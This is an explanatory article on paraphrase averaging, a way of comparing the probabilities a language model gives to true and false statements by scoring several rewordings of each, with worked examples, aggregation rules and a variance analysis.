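# Paraphrase averaging in language-model scoring

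## How a language model scores a sentence, and how wording affects the score

Paraphrase averaging, which is not an established term, compares the probabilities that a language model gives to competing statements. The researcher words each statement in several ways, scores every version and compares the statements' average scores. The method is for people who want to know whether a model has learned a fact and suspect that the result depends on the wording.

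A language model is a program that takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) introduces the idea with the fragment "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully ...", where the next word could plausibly be "blue" or "clear" but not "refrigerator". The model predicts tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary.

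### From tokens to a sentence score

A model that predicts one token at a time also gives a probability to any complete string. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a string $s$ with tokens $w_1, \dots, w_N$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

$$P(s) = \prod_{t=1}^{N} P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

Products of many small numbers soon become too small for a computer to represent, so in practice researchers take logarithms and add:

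$$\log P(s) = \sum_{t=1}^{N} \log P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

This sum is the log-likelihood, or log-probability, of the string. It is never above zero, and values closer to zero mean a more probable string.

Suppose a language model treats each word of "Canberra is in Australia" as one token and gives the words, in order, the invented probabilities 0.0001, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.6. The natural logarithms are −9.21, −1.61, −3.00 and −0.51, which add up to −14.33. If the last word is "Austria" instead, with a probability of 0.002 and a logarithm of −6.21, the total is −20.03. The first three terms are the same in both sums, so the whole gap of 5.70 comes from the last word. This gap means that the first sentence is 300 times as probable as the second.

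Masked language models, such as BERT, need a different method. They learn to predict a hidden token from the words on both sides of it, so the chain rule gives no direct sentence likelihood. *Masked Language Model Scoring* (2019) examined a substitute called the pseudo-log-likelihood, which is computed by hiding each token in turn, taking the log-probability the model gives to the correct token, and summing the results. This score can rank sentences, but it is not the logarithm of any sentence's probability. In *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, Kauf and Ivanova (2023) showed that it inflates the scores of words outside the model's vocabulary. The tokeniser splits such a word into fragments, and the visible fragments make the hidden one easy to predict. They corrected this by also hiding the fragments that come after it in the same word.

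Both kinds of scoring need token probabilities, which many commercial services withhold. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a mathematics benchmark, scores open-weight models by log-likelihood but has to rely on generated answers for closed ones. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) found that 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, return log-probabilities on request. Services that return them typically do so for only some of the candidate tokens, and only in the model's own response. Anyone who wants to score a given sentence therefore usually uses a model whose weights they can download.

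### Contrast pairs and the inference from them

A single log-likelihood, such as −14.33 for the Canberra sentence, is hard to interpret because it depends on the sentence's length and on how often people write about its subject. Researchers therefore use a contrast pair, two statements that differ in the content under test, and compare their scores. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompt-based methods may underestimate large language models' linguistic generalizations*, used 395 pairs similar to "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview". They also prompted the models to choose the more likely continuation. Across their experiments, with a few exceptions, reading the probabilities directly gave results as good as prompting or better, and a model could answer the prompt incorrectly but still order the two sentences correctly.

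For facts, the inference runs like this: the model gives the true sentence a higher probability than the false one, so it has encoded the fact. The step from the first clause to the second needs an argument, and the most careful one so far concerns grammar. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, treat a string as the product of two hidden variables, the message $m$ that a writer wants to convey and whether the writer expresses it grammatically ($g = 1$) or not ($g = 0$):

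$$P(s) = \sum_{m,\,g} P(s \mid m, g)\, P(g \mid m)\, P(m)$$

If two strings carry nearly the same message, $P(m)$ is nearly the same for both and the difference in score reflects grammar. If the messages differ, the difference in $P(m)$ can outweigh the effect of grammar. "Cordelia went to the store herself" is grammatical and "He went to the store herself" is not, yet a good model might score the second one higher, because sentences about an unnamed "he" are much more common than sentences about a Cordelia. Similarly, the small model GPT-2 gave the correct "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the incorrect "The moon emerge". Hu and colleagues tested this account on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. On standard English pairs, the models scored the grammatical sentence higher about 80% of the time. When they pooled the sentences and tried to separate grammatical from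 ungrammatical ones by score alone, the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, never exceeded 0.75.

Factual pairs reverse this design. Both sentences are grammatical, and their messages differ on purpose, so the comparison measures which message someone is more likely to write. The result is evidence about the fact only to the extent that truth, rather than some other difference between the sentences, explains the gap in scores.

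### What else moves the score

Longer sentences score lower almost regardless of their meaning, because each additional token multiplies the probability by a number below one.

Word frequency matters nearly as much. In *FreqBLiMP*, White and Arase (2026) rebuilt a standard set of grammatical contrast pairs with common, rare and very rare words. The log-probability per word was on average 2.58 points lower with the very rare words than with the common ones. Accuracy on the pairs fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points across seven base models, because a rare word lowers the scores of both sentences in a pair. This depends on the two sentences using equally rare words. Most factual pairs are no better balanced than "Australia" and "Austria", which are not equally common.

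The score also depends on the sentence pattern and the register, meaning the level of formality or the kind of text a phrase belongs to. Suppose that after "Canberra is" the model gives "within" a probability of 0.0001, against 0.05 for "in", and leaves the rest as before. "Canberra is within Australia" then scores −20.54, lower than the false "Canberra is in Austria" at −20.03. The preposition lowers the true sentence's score by more than its truth raises it. A matched template, which uses one sentence frame for both members of the pair, prevents this because "within" then lowers both scores equally. However, the frame can still change the odds between the two endings.

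The answer also has many wordings, and these compete for probability. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gave this effect its name. "Computer" and "PC" may express the same idea in a given context, but the probabilities of all continuations must add up to one, so whatever goes to "PC" is unavailable to "computer". The paper's main example is a multiple-choice question that asks what a human who wants to submerge himself in water should use. The options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. The sensible answer is "whirlpool bath", but much of the probability for the right idea goes to "bathtub", which is not on the list. When GPT-3 was asked for the most populous nation in North America, it scored "USA" higher than "Canada" but "U.S. of A." lower than "Canada".

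Holtzman and colleagues also showed that the wording of the answer was responsible for the difference in scores. Given "The bar closed because", GPT-3 gave "it was 3 AM" a log-probability of about −16 and the equally good "it was 3:30AM" about −20. When they instead scored the fixed phrase "the bar closed" after each reason, it got about −12 both times.

### Correcting for length and for common answers

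The oldest repair is length normalisation, which divides the log-likelihood of an answer $a$ to a question $q$ by the answer's length $|a|$, in tokens or in characters:

$$\frac{\log P(a \mid q)}{|a|}$$

The same division works for whole sentences. The table applies it to the Canberra example and adds one longer wording. All the probabilities are invented.

| Sentence | Token probabilities | Log-likelihood | Mean per token |
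|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra is in Australia | 0.0001, 0.2, 0.05, 0.6 | −14.33 | −3.58 |
| Canberra is in Austria | 0.0001, 0.2, 0.05, 0.002 | −20.03 | −5.01 |
| Canberra is situated within Australia | 0.0001, 0.2, 0.002, 0.03, 0.6 | −21.05 | −4.21 |
| Canberra is within Australia | 0.0001, 0.2, 0.0001, 0.6 | −20.54 | −5.14 |

With normalisation, the five-word sentence scores higher than the false one. Normalisation does not help "Canberra is within Australia", which has as many tokens as the false sentence and an unusual preposition.

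The PMI score (for pointwise mutual information) tackles a different problem, that some answers are improbable whatever the question. It subtracts the answer's log-probability without the question:

$$\text{PMI}(a; q) = \log P(a \mid q) - \log P(a)$$

"Whirlpool bath" is rare everywhere, so the subtraction corrects for its rarity and leaves only how much the question raised its probability. Holtzman and colleagues found that models estimated the bare $P(a)$ erratically, and replaced it with the probability of the answer after a short neutral cue such as "because" or "the answer is:". Their version was best or tied for best on 62.5% to 87% of 16 multiple-choice test sets, depending on the size of the GPT-2 or GPT-3 model. With the largest GPT-3, it raised accuracy on OpenBookQA, a science test, from 33.2% to 58.0%. It did badly on some test sets, though. On HellaSwag, where the task is to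 pick the sensible ending to a passage, it scored 53.5%, while length normalisation scored 77.2%. Holtzman and colleagues thought this was because the wrong endings there are odd in themselves, and the subtraction removes that oddness from the score.

Nobody has found a correction that works best everywhere. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) compared the options on 15 models for *OLMES*, a proposed evaluation standard. They prescribed the PMI score for three benchmarks, division by characters for five and no correction for two. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, judged scoring rules by how useful a signal they give during training. Among 26 models of 2 billion parameters, division by characters narrowly did best overall. The PMI score was best at separating models from chance, winning 66% of those comparisons, but it won only 18%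 on tracking improvement over training. On three larger models, it won only 17% of the comparisons on separating models from chance, though Qian and colleagues call the differences suggestive because they tested so few models.

The PMI score also does little to reduce the effect of the question's wording. Holtzman and colleagues tested one sentiment-classification task with fifteen prompt templates. With the PMI score, the largest GPT-3 averaged 74.8% accuracy, with a standard deviation across templates of 14.0 points, only slightly below the 15.7 points for raw probabilities.

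### When a correlation is spurious

One possible reason templates differ so much is that models learn which sentence patterns go with which content. Such links are not necessarily spurious. Informally, a correlation is spurious if it helps on the training data but is unreliable elsewhere. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) responds to a stricter proposal, under which any correlation between a single word and the correct label is spurious. Its toy example is a set of restaurant reviews in which pizza tends to get praise and sushi tends to get complaints. A parameter $\alpha$ sets the strength of the link, and a fraction $(1+\alpha)/2$ of pizza reviews are positive. At $\alpha = 0.6$ that is 80%, so the word "pizza" predicts a good review. The word "delicious" does too, but replacing it with "disappointing" changes a review's sentiment, while replacing "pizza" with "sushi"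 does not.

Only the pizza link is spurious in the causal sense, because the feature helps predict the label but changing the feature would not change the label. Such a link is fragile and may not hold in another town, where people may prefer sushi. A correlation alone therefore does not show a threat to robustness. Almost every word correlates with the label to some degree, and Eisenstein concludes that identifying the correlations that could cause harm requires knowledge of the subject.

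The same test applies to scoring. Changing "in" to "within" does not change which country Canberra is in, so if it changes which country wins, the wording is the cause. A spurious syntactic correlation is a learned link of this kind, between a sentence pattern and a topic or answer, that changes the score without reflecting knowledge of the fact. For example, if a model's training text used some phrase mostly about European countries, the phrase could favour "Austria" over "Australia" whatever the city. Researchers who control the training text can create such links deliberately. Many links between pattern and topic are harmless, though. "Is the capital of" appears with place names in any large body of text, and if it raises the scores of both members of a pair equally, their ranking does not change.

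Paraphrase averaging is meant to reduce the effect of the links that change the ranking. Dividing by length cannot remove that effect, and the PMI score, which adjusts for how common an answer is in general, does not reliably remove it either. Paraphrase averaging scores several rewordings of each statement and compares the means. It assumes that the links vary between wordings and partly cancel, while whatever the model has encoded about the fact shifts the score in the same direction under every wording.

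## How paraphrase averaging is done

No single paper seems to have introduced paraphrase averaging, and researchers developed most of its parts for other purposes. The closest precedent is *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2019), which tested BERT on facts with several fill-in-the-blank prompts, such as "DirectX is developed by ..." and "DirectX is created by ...", and averaged each candidate answer's log-probability across the prompts. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) added up the probabilities of answers with the same meaning, because a model that splits its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris" is not uncertain about the capital of France. In a survey of 28 models, *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) summed over answers with the same meaning, then averaged over six forms of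 each question. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) uses the same average to make results depend less on the syntax of the prompt.

The fullest written procedure is ParaEval, which Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) describe in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* They paraphrase every option of a multiple-choice question, though they then keep each option's highest score instead of the mean. Put together, these precedents suggest the following steps:

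1. Fix the contrast: write down the two statements and what differs between them.
2. Write or generate paraphrases of both statements, in equal numbers and by the same method.
3. Check that each paraphrase keeps the meaning of its statement.
4. Remove duplicates, and any paraphrase that fits both statements.
5. Compute the log-likelihood of every remaining paraphrase.
6. Combine the scores on each side with an aggregation rule.
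7. Compare the two results and report how much the difference varies between paraphrases.

Researchers should fix the paraphrases and the aggregation rule before looking at the scores, because with enough wordings to choose from, some selection will probably favour either statement. In *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, Dixon (2026) treats the chosen phrases as part of the measuring instrument and compares changing them after the test to altering a laboratory scale once the desired result is known.

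### Matched templates and free paraphrases

With matched templates, the researcher writes several sentence frames, such as "The capital of Australia is X", and puts both answers into each.

With free paraphrases, a person or a model rewords each statement separately, so the frames differ between the two sides. Sometimes this is the only choice. Options such as "the direction of the motion" and "the amount of distance traveled during motion" have no common frame to reword, so Janeiro and colleagues rewrite each one individually. The drawback is that some of the difference in score comes from the frames, and the researcher has to hope that this part averages out.

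Researchers generate most paraphrases by machine because benchmarks are large. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to produce five rewordings of each of 53,966 questions, and the model refused only 31. Jiang and colleagues instead translated each prompt into seven German versions and each of those into seven English ones, then ranked the 49 results by round-trip probability. The instructions in *Factual Confidence of LLMs* (2024) are a good template for factual sentences: each paraphrase must keep every detail, add none, sound natural and differ from earlier versions.

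The correct and incorrect answers need the same treatment. In ParaEval, Janeiro and colleagues tested a model with one billion parameters on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. When they paraphrased only the correct answers and kept the best score for each, accuracy rose from 33.3% to 62.5%. When they paraphrased all the options, it rose only to 34.0%, so almost the entire gain in the first test came from giving the correct answers more chances.

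Their own procedure has a small asymmetry of this kind. Before rewording the options, the paraphrasing model answers the question in its own words, and the researchers add this answer to the set only if it is correct. Only the correct option can therefore get a wording that someone would naturally use to answer the question. The effect seems small, since taking the best paraphrase raised the scores of correct and wrong options by amounts that typically differed by less than 0.3 points of log-likelihood.

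### Checking the meaning

The usual test of a paraphrase is mutual implication: each sentence must follow from the other. Nighojkar and Licato (2021) adopted this definition in *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task*. Many plausible rewordings fail the test. For example, Jiang and colleagues mined the prompt "x who converted to y" from Wikipedia for a person's religion, but most members of a religion never converted to it. The result also depends on the fact in question. "Seat of government" can replace "capital" for Australia but not for the Netherlands, where the capital is Amsterdam and the government sits in The Hague.

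Rewording a sentence heavily makes it harder to keep the meaning. Nighojkar and Licato paid people to rewrite sentences with the same meaning but as different a structure as possible. Of 5,007 attempts, 65% passed the test of mutual implication. T5, a language model they trained for the same task, passed on 60% of its attempts with one set of sentences and 23% with another set, drawn from Twitter. A classifier judged every attempt, so some failures may be its mistakes.

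Kuhn and colleagues used a similar classifier, which decides whether one sentence follows from another, and ran it in both directions. They labelled 300 answers by hand and found that it was right 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another. But this test can be too strict. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) gives the example of two accurate descriptions of what happens to heated ice, which failed because they presented the information in a different order. A filter this strict leaves mostly near-copies of the original, so averaging over them gives little information about how the model scores other wordings.

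In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) manually checked about 5,000 paraphrases of task instructions generated by GPT-3.5, and accepted 90% for one benchmark and 84% for another. They concluded that manual checking is unnecessary. That may be true for their purposes, with roughly 200 paraphrases per task, but skipping the check is risky with only five. If each paraphrase has a 90% chance of being valid, independently of the others, 41% of five-paraphrase sets will contain at least one invalid paraphrase, which has a fifth of the weight in the mean.

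Checking a paraphrase only against its original can also miss that it no longer fits the question. In a small check of ParaEval's paraphrases, one question asked for two terms that describe weather. The paraphrasing model had turned "wind direction and amount of erosion" into "how much erosion occurs and which way the wind blows". The reviewers agreed that the content was the same but objected that the new version was no longer two terms.

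ParaEval treats two versions as duplicates if they match after capitalization, punctuation and articles are ignored. It also deletes a new version that matches one from a different option. This matching misses sentences that are worded differently but follow from both options, which only a check of meaning would find. For example, "Australia's capital is in the south-east of the country" follows from both the statement that the capital is Canberra and the statement that it is Sydney, given where the two cities are, so it cannot help to separate them.

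### Three aggregation rules

Suppose that a statement has paraphrases $a_1, \dots, a_k$, with log-likelihoods $\ell_i = \log P(a_i)$. The mean is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ell_i = \log \left( \prod_{i=1}^{k} P(a_i) \right)^{1/k}$$

The right-hand side is the logarithm of the geometric mean of the probabilities. A geometric mean is high only if none of the probabilities is extremely low, so the score is high roughly when the statement is likely in every wording. Jiang and colleagues chose to average logarithms partly because doing so penalises an answer that is very unlikely under any one prompt.

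The maximum, $\max_i \ell_i$, measures how likely the statement is in its most likely wording. Janeiro and colleagues prefer it because they want to know whether a model has the fact in any form, and they regard the mean as a measure of robustness to phrasing. Mizrahi and colleagues make a similar distinction for accuracy scores, arguing that developers of a general model may care about its average over many instructions, while those building a single product can use whichever instruction works best.

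Log-sum-exp adds up the probabilities and takes the logarithm of the total:

$$\log \sum_{i=1}^{k} e^{\ell_i} = \log \sum_{i=1}^{k} P(a_i)$$

Log-sum-exp measures how likely the statement is in total, over all the wordings scored. With $k$ paraphrases, the total is at least its largest term and at most $k$ times that term, so log-sum-exp lies between the maximum and the maximum plus $\log k$. With five paraphrases, log-sum-exp and the maximum differ by at most 1.61. Adding paraphrases to one side can raise either score but never lower it, which is another reason to use the same number on each side.

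Dixon uses an example to show when the total probability of the paraphrases is the right quantity. A model reads a patient's record and gives "urgent review" a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15. When the prompt is reworded but contains the same information, the probabilities are 0.20 and 0.40. Both phrases mean that the case is urgent, and their total is 0.60 each time. The maximum falls from 0.45 to 0.40 and the geometric mean rises from 0.26 to 0.28, although the probability of the urgent meaning has not changed. Dixon treats the 0.60 as a measurement of language that must be calibrated against known cases to estimate the chance that the patient needs urgent care. In the example, calibration might change it to 0.51.

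In a sum like this, no phrase may belong to two meanings, or its probability counts twice. Each phrase must also be complete. "Canberra is the capital" is the beginning of "Canberra is the capital of Australia", so their probabilities overlap unless each score includes the end of the text. The researcher never has all the phrases, and the probability of the missing ones is unknown, not zero. Dixon proves a bound on the resulting error. If the errors in grouping and scoring add up to 0.03 and the listed meanings cover 80% of the model's probability, the errors in the final shares add up to at most 0.075. If they cover only 20%, the bound is 0.30. Short answers to a narrow question can reach good coverage, but whole sentences cannot, because even a common sentence has a probability of perhaps one in a million, and nobody knows how much more goes to wordings the researcher did not think of.

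Adding probabilities also makes sense only for alternatives in one context. Scherrer and colleagues' six question forms are six different contexts, each with its own probabilities for the answers, so they take a plain average of the probabilities over the forms. The logarithm of this average equals log-sum-exp minus $\log k$, so adding and averaging rank statements identically when each statement has $k$ paraphrases. Scherrer and colleagues weight the forms equally but note that the analyst chooses the weights. Nobody has a natural distribution over the ways people might ask something, and different weights can lead to different conclusions.

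### A worked example

The table compares the true statement "Canberra is the capital of Australia" with the false statement "Sydney is the capital of Australia" in five matched templates. All the scores are invented.

| Template | Canberra | Sydney | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| X is the capital of Australia | −14 | −12 | −2 |
| The capital of Australia is X | −19 | −21 | +2 |
| Australia has X as its capital | −23 | −26 | +3 |
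| Australia's capital is X | −17 | −20 | +3 |
| The city that serves as Australia's capital is X | −27 | −31 | +4 |
| **Mean** | −20 | −22 | +2.0 |
| **Maximum** | −14 | −12 | −2 |
| **Log-sum-exp** | −13.9 | −12.0 | −1.9 |

A researcher who scored only the first template would conclude that the model has the capital wrong. Sydney may score higher there because the city opens the sentence, and more sentences begin with "Sydney" than with "Canberra". In the other four templates, Australia comes before the city and the true statement scores higher, so the mean favours Canberra.

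The maximum and log-sum-exp favour Sydney. The first template accounts for about 95% of the total probability on the Canberra side and nearly all of it on the Sydney side, so these two rules come close to scoring the first sentence alone. They correctly reflect that this model is more likely to produce one of the Sydney sentences than one of the Canberra sentences. The mean gives every template the same weight, including the fifth, which hardly anyone would write, so a single unlikely sentence can change the result. If the Canberra version of that template scored −47 instead of −27, the Canberra mean would drop to −24 and the result would reverse, while log-sum-exp would stay the same to several decimal places.

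Even the result for the mean is uncertain. The five differences have a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 2.35, so the standard error is 2.35/√5, or about 1.05. The usual 95% interval, from Student's t distribution, runs from −0.9 to 4.9. It includes zero, so five templates are not enough to establish that the mean difference is nonzero. If the mean and standard deviation stayed the same, eight templates would be just enough to exclude zero.

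Pairing greatly reduces the standard error of the difference. If the same ten scores came from free paraphrases, with no Canberra sentence matched to a Sydney sentence, the standard error would be 3.9, because it would include the variation between frames that pairing cancels. Free paraphrases therefore need many more sentences for the same precision.

The interval also treats the templates as a random sample of wordings, which they are not. Four of the five put the city after "Australia", and a mean over paraphrases depends on the mix of wording types. If the researcher had used three templates like the first one, each with a difference of −2, and only the second and third from the table, the mean difference would have been −0.2, in favour of Sydney.

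*Say It Another Way* (2025) measured effects that such a mixture can hide, using the model Gemma3-12B and BBQ, a set of questions about social bias. Paraphrases that changed the grammatical voice, such as from active to passive, lowered accuracy by 7.34 points on disability questions and raised it by 3.1 points on sexual orientation questions. When the type of paraphrase was not controlled, the changes were −3.49 and +0.22 points, respectively. Reporting the difference for each type of template, as well as the overall mean, would reveal effects like these.

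When a test covers many facts, the standard error is based on the number of facts, so ten paraphrases of one fact count as one case. For each model, Dixon measured each of 520 scenarios five times and counted 520 cases, not 2,600.

### Unequal lengths

Length is the main practical problem for the mean, because longer sentences score lower. Suppose each token contributes −3 on average, and the free paraphrases average eight tokens for the Canberra statement and six for the Sydney statement. The means are then −24 and −18. This gap of 6 points is three times the one in the worked example, and it comes entirely from length. Adding more paraphrases does not remove the gap if one statement's paraphrases are still longer on average.

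ParaEval's instructions specify a short, a medium and a long paraphrase. This suits the maximum, which the long version need not affect, but a mean would depend heavily on the long version's length. However, the maximum can favor whichever option has the shortest paraphrase. Janeiro and colleagues checked for this and found that their method chose the shortest option in 33.8% of English questions, the same share as with the original wordings. Always choosing the shortest would have given an accuracy of about 25%, close to chance. Short paraphrases were therefore not the main reason for their results, but these checks did not cover the mean.

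One remedy is to normalise for length before averaging. Kuhn and colleagues say that this has worked well in practice but has little theoretical justification so far. Normalisation can also replace one bias with another, because a stock phrase such as "it is a well-known fact that" adds several highly predictable tokens, which raise the score per token without adding information.

Matched templates avoid most of the problem because the frame has the same length on both sides, but the answers may still differ in length. If the tokeniser splits "Canberra" into two tokens and keeps "Sydney" whole, the extra token can shift the score in the same direction in every template, and averaging will not remove that shift. Jiang and colleagues avoided this by testing only facts with single-token answers and scoring only that token, so prompt length never entered the score.

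### The paraphrasing model's style

A model that writes paraphrases has its own style, such as a formal tone or frequent use of certain constructions. If the scored model gives that style a high probability, the paraphrases will score well for reasons unrelated to the fact. This is harmless if the true and false statements gain equally. But the paraphrasing model has usually learned the relevant facts too, so it may write fluent versions of the true statement and stilted versions of the false one, or even correct the false one while rewording it.

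Janeiro and colleagues tried three paraphrasing models. On HellaSwag, their smallest English model scored 44.5% with the original endings. When they paraphrased only the correct ending, it scored 48.0% with Gemini's paraphrases, 50.2% with Claude's and 59.0% with GPT-5's. When they paraphrased all the endings, it scored between 41.5% and 44.1%, so the choice of paraphrasing model changed the score by at most 2.6 points instead of 11.

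A paraphrasing model can also contribute knowledge. One ParaEval question is about identifying a mineral, and the correct answer is "Drag an edge of the mineral across a tile". The scored model gave this answer a log-likelihood of −28.9 and chose a different option. When the answer was paraphrased as "Streak test", it scored −10.6 and the model chose it. Janeiro and colleagues count this as knowledge that the original wording had hidden. However, the paraphrase names the procedure that the original describes, so it tests slightly different knowledge, because the scored model no longer has to connect the description with the name.

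Using several paraphrasing models and comparing their results is a reasonable precaution. For a small number of facts, matched templates written by hand are safer, because both sides of the comparison then have the same style.

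## What averaging removes in theory, and what it leaves

In the Canberra example, the mean score over five templates was higher for the true statement, even though the first template gave the false one a higher score. Whether averaging corrected an error or gave the right answer by chance depends on what the scores consist of. The simplest useful model treats each log-likelihood as a sum of separate effects.

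### The parts of a score

Let $\ell_{cj}$ be the log-likelihood of statement $c$ (true, $T$, or false, $F$) in template $j$. Then

$$\ell_{cj} = \mu + \alpha_c + \beta_j + \gamma_{cj} + \varepsilon_{cj}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all the scores. The content effect $\alpha_c$ is how far statement $c$'s average score over all templates lies above or below $\mu$, and the form effect $\beta_j$ is how far template $j$'s average score over both statements lies above or below $\mu$. The interaction $\gamma_{cj}$ is the extra amount by which a template suits one statement better than the other, as when a template that opens with the city suits Sydney.

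The last term, $\varepsilon_{cj}$, is noise, meaning the part of the score that would change if someone retrained the same model with the data in another order. There is almost no measurement error, because a trained model gives a sentence the same score every time, apart from rounding. Separating the noise from the interaction requires more than one model, so the rest of this section counts it as part of the interaction.

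The table splits the invented scores from the worked example into these parts. The scores have an overall mean of −21, and the content effects are +1 for Canberra and −1 for Sydney.

| Template | Form effect | Interaction, Canberra | Interaction, Sydney | Canberra minus Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X is the capital of Australia | +8.0 | −2.0 | +2.0 | −2 |
| The capital of Australia is X | +1.0 | 0 | 0 | +2 |
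| Australia has X as its capital | −3.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +3 |
| Australia's capital is X | +2.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +3 |
| The city that serves as Australia's capital is X | −8.0 | +1.0 | −1.0 | +4 |

The form effects span 16 points and the content effects only 2, so a comparison between a Canberra sentence in one frame and a Sydney sentence in another would mostly measure the frames. With a matched template, the difference within each pair is

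$$D_j = \ell_{Tj} - \ell_{Fj} = (\alpha_T - \alpha_F) + (\gamma_{Tj} - \gamma_{Fj})$$

The form effect has dropped out completely, and a single template is enough to remove it. Averaging does a different job. Over $n$ templates,

$$\bar{D} = (\alpha_T - \alpha_F) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (\gamma_{Tj} - \gamma_{Fj})$$

and the second term shrinks if the interactions point in different directions from one template to the next. A spurious syntactic correlation can sit in either place. If a phrase raises the scores of all Australian cities, it belongs to the form effect and does no harm in a matched pair. If it raises one city more than the other, it belongs to the interaction, and only averaging can reduce it. Free paraphrases have no common frame to subtract, so averaging has to deal with the form effects as well, and those are usually much larger.

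The interactions in the table sum to zero for each city only because the content effect is calculated by averaging over these five templates. Another five templates would give a different value. The researcher wants the average over all reasonable wordings, so the method's error is the difference between that average and the value in the table.

### How much a mean of similar paraphrases is worth

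The error $e_i$ of paraphrase $i$ is its difference score minus the average over all reasonable wordings. If the errors were independent and each had standard deviation $s$, the mean of $n$ of them would have standard deviation $s/\sqrt{n}$, which falls towards zero as $n$ grows. But paraphrases from one person or one model resemble each other. They may all put the city last or all sound like an encyclopedia, and then their errors tend to have the same sign.

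Let $r$ be the correlation between the errors of any two paraphrases in a set. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. There are $n$ variances of $s^2$ and $n(n-1)$ covariances of $rs^2$, so

$$\operatorname{Var}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i\right) = \frac{ns^2 + n(n-1)rs^2}{n^2} = \frac{s^2\,(1+(n-1)r)}{n}$$

The same expression can be written as

$$rs^2 + \frac{(1-r)s^2}{n}$$

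As the number of paraphrases grows, the second term goes to zero and the first does not change. It is as if each error had a part common to the whole set, with variance $rs^2$, and a part of its own, which is the only part that averaging removes.

The table gives the standard deviation of the mean when $s = 4$.

| Paraphrases | $r = 0$ | $r = 0.1$ | $r = 0.3$ | $r = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
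| 5 | 1.79 | 2.12 | 2.65 | 3.30 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 1.52 | 2.32 | 3.15 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 1.32 | 2.22 | 3.11 |
| No limit | 0 | 1.26 | 2.19 | 3.10 |

At a correlation of $r = 0.3$, averaging twenty paraphrases lowers the standard deviation to about 2.3, compared with 0.9 if they were independent. About three independent paraphrases would lower it as much, and adding more correlated ones can't raise that equivalent number above $1/r$, or about 3.3. Five paraphrases with a correlation of 0.1 lower the standard deviation slightly more than an unlimited number with a correlation of 0.3.

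The variety of the paraphrases therefore matters more than their number. Suppose that wordings fall into families, such as headlines, encyclopedia sentences, dialogue and quiz questions, and that errors correlate at 0.6 within a family and 0.1 between families. Twenty paraphrases from one family give a standard deviation of 3.15, while four paraphrases, one from each family, give 2.28. (With unequal correlations, $r$ in the formula becomes the average over all pairs.) But heavier rewording makes it harder to preserve the meaning, so a researcher who wants more variety has to reject more of the paraphrases.

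The common part of the error can't be detected from the scores of a single fact. If all twenty paraphrases are off by 2 points in the same direction, the shift doesn't change the scatter among them. In the example with $r = 0.3$, that scatter would typically have a variance of $(1-r)s^2 = 11.2$, from which a researcher would calculate a standard error of about 0.75. The real uncertainty is 2.3, three times as large. The interval computed earlier for the five Canberra templates is too narrow for the same reason, unless their errors are independent. To estimate $r$, a researcher needs many facts whose true status is known, or deliberate variation of the wording by type.

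### Test sentences are a sample

Herbert Clark, a psychologist at Stanford, raised the same problem about psychology experiments in his 1973 paper *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, whose title gave the mistake its name. Suppose an experiment finds that people read twenty particular nouns faster than twenty particular verbs. By testing more people, the experimenter can become as certain as they like about these forty words. But for a claim about nouns and verbs in general, the words are a sample too.

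A fixed effect is a factor whose tested values are the only ones of interest. A random effect is one whose values come from a larger population that the researcher wants to draw conclusions about. *Intuitive Logic Revisited*, a paper on the psychology of reasoning, points out that a researcher who tests a few syllogisms usually wants to say something about all syllogisms, and so should treat them as random. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson simulated tests that treat only the people or only the words as a sample, and so treat the other as fixed. In extreme cases, these tests produced false positives at least ten times as often as they should.

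The templates in a factual test are in the position of Clark's words. Suppose a researcher puts $m$ facts through the same $n$ templates and averages all the differences. If the facts, the templates and their combinations vary independently, the variance of the grand mean is

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{fact}}^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{template}}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{rest}}^2}{mn}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{template}}$ describes how much templates differ in the advantage they give to true statements on average. Take 1,000 facts and four templates, with standard deviations of 5 for facts, 1 for templates and 3 for the rest. The standard deviation of the grand mean is 0.53. A researcher who counted only the facts as a sample would report 0.17, and adding another 9,000 facts would hardly change the true figure, because nearly all of it comes from the four templates. Basing the standard error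 on the number of facts is correct if the claim concerns those four templates alone, or if each fact has templates of its own.

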